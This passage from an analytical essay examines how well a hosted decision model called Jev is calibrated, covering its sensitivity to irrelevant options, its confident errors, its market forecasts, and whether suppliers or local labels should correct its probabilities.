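A confidence that stays the same under rewording isn't necessarily good either, since a method that ignores the answer would also be very stable. Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 language models. Most gave a similar confidence when the prompt changed and the answer didn't, but they were poor at distinguishing answers with different meanings.

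The list of options matters too. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this with 299,463 calls to Jev. All three work for the company AltSlate Labs, but they registered their hypotheses and froze their analysis code before collecting the data. They took messages on which Jev was uncertain between the right label and a wrong one, first offered it only those two labels, then added a third.

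Every kind of added option changed the odds between the original two. The typical shift in log-odds was 0.20 to 0.52, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 from random variation between identical calls. A shift of 0.2 turns a 70/30 split into 74/26, and a shift of 0.52 turns it into 80/20. Even an option from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, shifted the log-odds by at least 0.2. With 255 options, the typical shift was about 1, enough to turn 70/30 into 86/14 or 46/54.

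Some of this is reasonable. When the researchers added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the right answer's probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, and the paraphrase took most of its share from the original wrong answer. A model that scored each option separately would have cut the right answer's probability to about 0.49. The result also supports Hume's inference that the options within a question influence one another. But adding an unrelated option should not change the odds between the other two.

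Adding one option hardly changed Jev's accuracy or calibration error over the whole set of messages, but it did change the probabilities for individual messages. A company that adds a team to its routing list should therefore check its thresholds again, even if the new team rarely gets any mail.

On these data, listing the right answer first instead of second, with no other change, shifted its average probability by less than one percentage point. Adding other questions to the same request made no difference, as TypeSafe promises. Open models can be more sensitive to how a question is presented. *Typed Decision Models* cites a test in which changing the names of yes-or-no options flipped one encoder's answer 76.9% of the time and another's 19.5%.

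Jev does worst when it has to choose between outcomes of pure chance. In a test that Islam quotes from a GitHub post, Jev predicted a one on all 400 rolls of a fair die, with an average probability of 82.9%, and was right 19% of the time. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) compares Jev with known probabilities more systematically. The average overlap with the true distribution was 0.918 for yes-or-no questions and 0.886 for scores. Jev did worse on choice questions because it tended to give an option a very high probability whenever the option's true probability was 0.5 or more. Training on the most likely answer instead of the full distribution would produce this pattern, but nobody outside TypeSafe knows whether that is the cause.

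Users could instead ask a separate yes-or-no question about each option. Rajput and colleagues found that the answers then barely depended on the option list, but the option with the highest probability of "yes" was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than the answer to a single choice question. Asking separate questions makes more sense for estimating chances than for sorting mail.

### Confident errors that no rescaling finds

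Jev gave its answer a probability of 1.0 on about 505 of Islam's 1,232 messages, and about 13 of those answers were wrong. Recalibration can lower all 505 probabilities to 0.975, which would be calibrated, but it can't separate the 13 wrong answers from the rest because they all have the same score. On 6.2% of all the messages, Jev gave the right label a probability of exactly 0, so falling back on its second choice wouldn't help. Some of these labels may be disputable, since several of the 77 categories overlap.

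Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so a 0 probably means anything below 0.005. The log loss penalty for a wrong 0 or 1 therefore depends mostly on how the evaluation handles rounding. Zhuang and colleagues replaced every 0 with one in a million to keep the loss finite. On DL21, Jev returned exactly 0 or 1 for 1,006 pairs and was on the wrong side for 158 of them. Each of those errors has a log loss of 13.8, and together they account for 0.78 of Jev's average log loss of 1.315. Replacing 0 with 0.005 would have cut the average to about 0.83.

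Missing information can also produce confident errors. In one TypedBench test, the researchers removed the line stating the customer's plan from the tickets, which left two priority levels equally possible. Jev still put an average probability of 0.89 on one level, while the open Qwen-based decoder models split their probability between the two. Jev was underconfident on the complete tickets, so a correction fitted to those would make it even more confident on the incomplete ones.

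A similar problem arises when the right answer isn't on the list. When "none of the above" was the correct option, Jev chose it only about half the time. Without that option, Jev was nearly as confident as on ordinary tickets. The larger open decoders almost always chose "none of the above" when they should have, so this is a weakness of Jev and not of decision models in general.

Sometimes a model doesn't rank examples accurately enough for the task. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, gave six models 100 records of an AI agent that helps people rent apartments, and asked which contained an error such as a failed booking. (Husain sells a course on evaluating AI systems.) They wanted at least 80% of flagged records to contain errors and at least 80% of errors to be flagged. OpenAI's decision model, Perplexity's Decider and Liquid's d1-ultra met both targets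 at some threshold. Jev, Liquid's smaller d1 and Cloudflare's Clef Flash couldn't meet both at any threshold, so rescaling their probabilities would not have helped.

With 100 records, the boundary between those groups is uncertain. Even if half of the records contained errors, a measured rate of 80% would have a standard error of about six points. Still, the test matches what many users need, because it measures whether a model is good enough for a stated purpose rather than how it ranks on a leaderboard.

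### Events that happen only once

Each real event happens only once, so the calibration of forecasts can be measured only over many questions. For forecasts around 0.7, it takes roughly 340 independent questions to detect a gap of five percentage points between the forecast probability and the observed frequency with reasonable certainty.

Forecasting is a useful test because the model can't have seen outcomes that came after its training. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* tested Jev 1.14's forecasts on the Nasdaq-100, an index of large technology and other companies. Zając and Dyrek first gave Jev pairs of statements about past market events, one true and one false. For March 2023, Jev gave the true statement a probability 0.91 higher than the false one. By January 2025 the difference had disappeared, so they tested forecasts only from that month on.

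Jev used the headlines from each of 88 weeks to estimate the probability that the index would be lower four weeks later. Its forecasts averaged 0.48, but the index fell only 38% of the time. The forecasts stayed between 0.45 and 0.54, even in the week of the April 2025 tariff announcement, and were no better than chance at separating falls from rises. Shifting them to the historical base rate reduced the calibration error from 0.101 to 0.015.

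Always forecasting the historical rate had an error of only 0.010, so the improvement from shifting the forecasts is less impressive than it looks. The shifted forecasts were calibrated because the market happened to fall about as often as it usually does, just as the spam filter that gives every message 0.6 is calibrated if 0.6 matches the overall rate. The 88 weeks are also weaker evidence of overconfidence than they seem, because the four-week periods overlap. Only about 22 are independent, so the observed 38% has a standard error of about ten percentage points. A better reason to think 0.48 is too high is that the index fell in 37% of four-week periods since 1985.

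Jev did worse on rare events. A fall of more than 10% happens about 4% of the time, but Jev gave it an average probability of 24% with headlines and 16% with price data. For the ordinary forecasts, Platt scaling and isotonic regression were fitted to at most 87 past outcomes and made the forecasts worse than the historical rate. When there are few outcomes, a base rate from long records is a better correction than a curve fitted to a few dozen cases.

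The researchers also simulated an investor who used the forecasts to decide how much to put into the index. The investor earned 3.1% a year using the raw forecasts and 14.5% using the shifted ones, compared with 15.3% from holding the index fund. In a rising market, any change that made the investor buy more would have looked good, so the simulation only illustrates how a constant error can affect decisions.

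Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, provide a more demanding standard. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.037 for the probabilities implied by market prices. Comparing this with Jev's 0.101 would be unfair, because the questions were different and traders bring much of the relevant news to a market. Sharma and colleagues cite KalshiBench, a 2025 benchmark of prediction-market questions settled after the models' training ended, on which language models were systematically overconfident.

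These results don't show how well a model could do if its developer trained it on real outcomes. A developer could train on thousands of settled questions, but TypeSafe hasn't said whether Jev's training included any. A fair comparison with markets or human forecasters would use forecasts made on the same questions on the same day.

### The supplier's view and the local-data view

The 22 choice datasets support the supplier's view. The median calibration error was 0.028 without any local labels, which is better than many companies would get from their own classifier. Local training also gives little protection against change. When Iqbal and colleagues moderately changed how common each answer was, Jev's calibration error grew by at most 1.7 points more than that of a classifier fine-tuned on the task.

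But TypeSafe promises calibration on a user's own questions, not on the median dataset. Jev was overconfident on banking messages and search results, and underconfident on crash reports and generated tickets. No single correction built into the model could fix all four. Users can't easily tell in advance which kind of error they will get, because the best warning sign is low accuracy, which they can't measure without labels. Molas makes this argument, and the results mostly support it.

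It is less clear how far a correction carries over. The one that Zhuang and colleagues fitted on DL19 worked on DL21, which has the same question and grading standard. On four other search collections, including news articles and Covid research, the correction raised Jev's average calibration error from 0.175 to 0.206 and its Brier score from 0.197 to 0.214, although it improved log loss. But those collections also count a passage as relevant at a lower grade, so the correction may have failed because the definition of "relevant" changed rather than because the subject did.

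A better test would keep the question fixed and vary only the organization. Suppose 30 companies each label 1,000 recent messages, all written after the model's training ended, using the same definitions. Each company sets aside half of its messages for testing, and the researchers compare four sets of probabilities on them:

- Jev's raw probabilities
- Jev's probabilities when the prompt describes the company and its base rates
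- the raw probabilities with a correction fitted on the other 29 companies
- the raw probabilities with a correction fitted on the company's own labels

If the raw probabilities do about as well as the locally corrected ones, the supplier is right. If they do worse, but the correction from the other companies removes the difference, Jev has a general error on this kind of question, which TypeSafe could fix for everyone. If only the company's own labels remove it, Molas is right. The version with the description may supply the local information without any labels, in which case much of what the supplier promised would still hold.

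With 500 test messages per company, an accuracy of about 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a five-point gap at a single company would be visible. Jev's fees for the whole experiment would be a few dollars, and nearly all the cost would come from labelling 30,000 messages.
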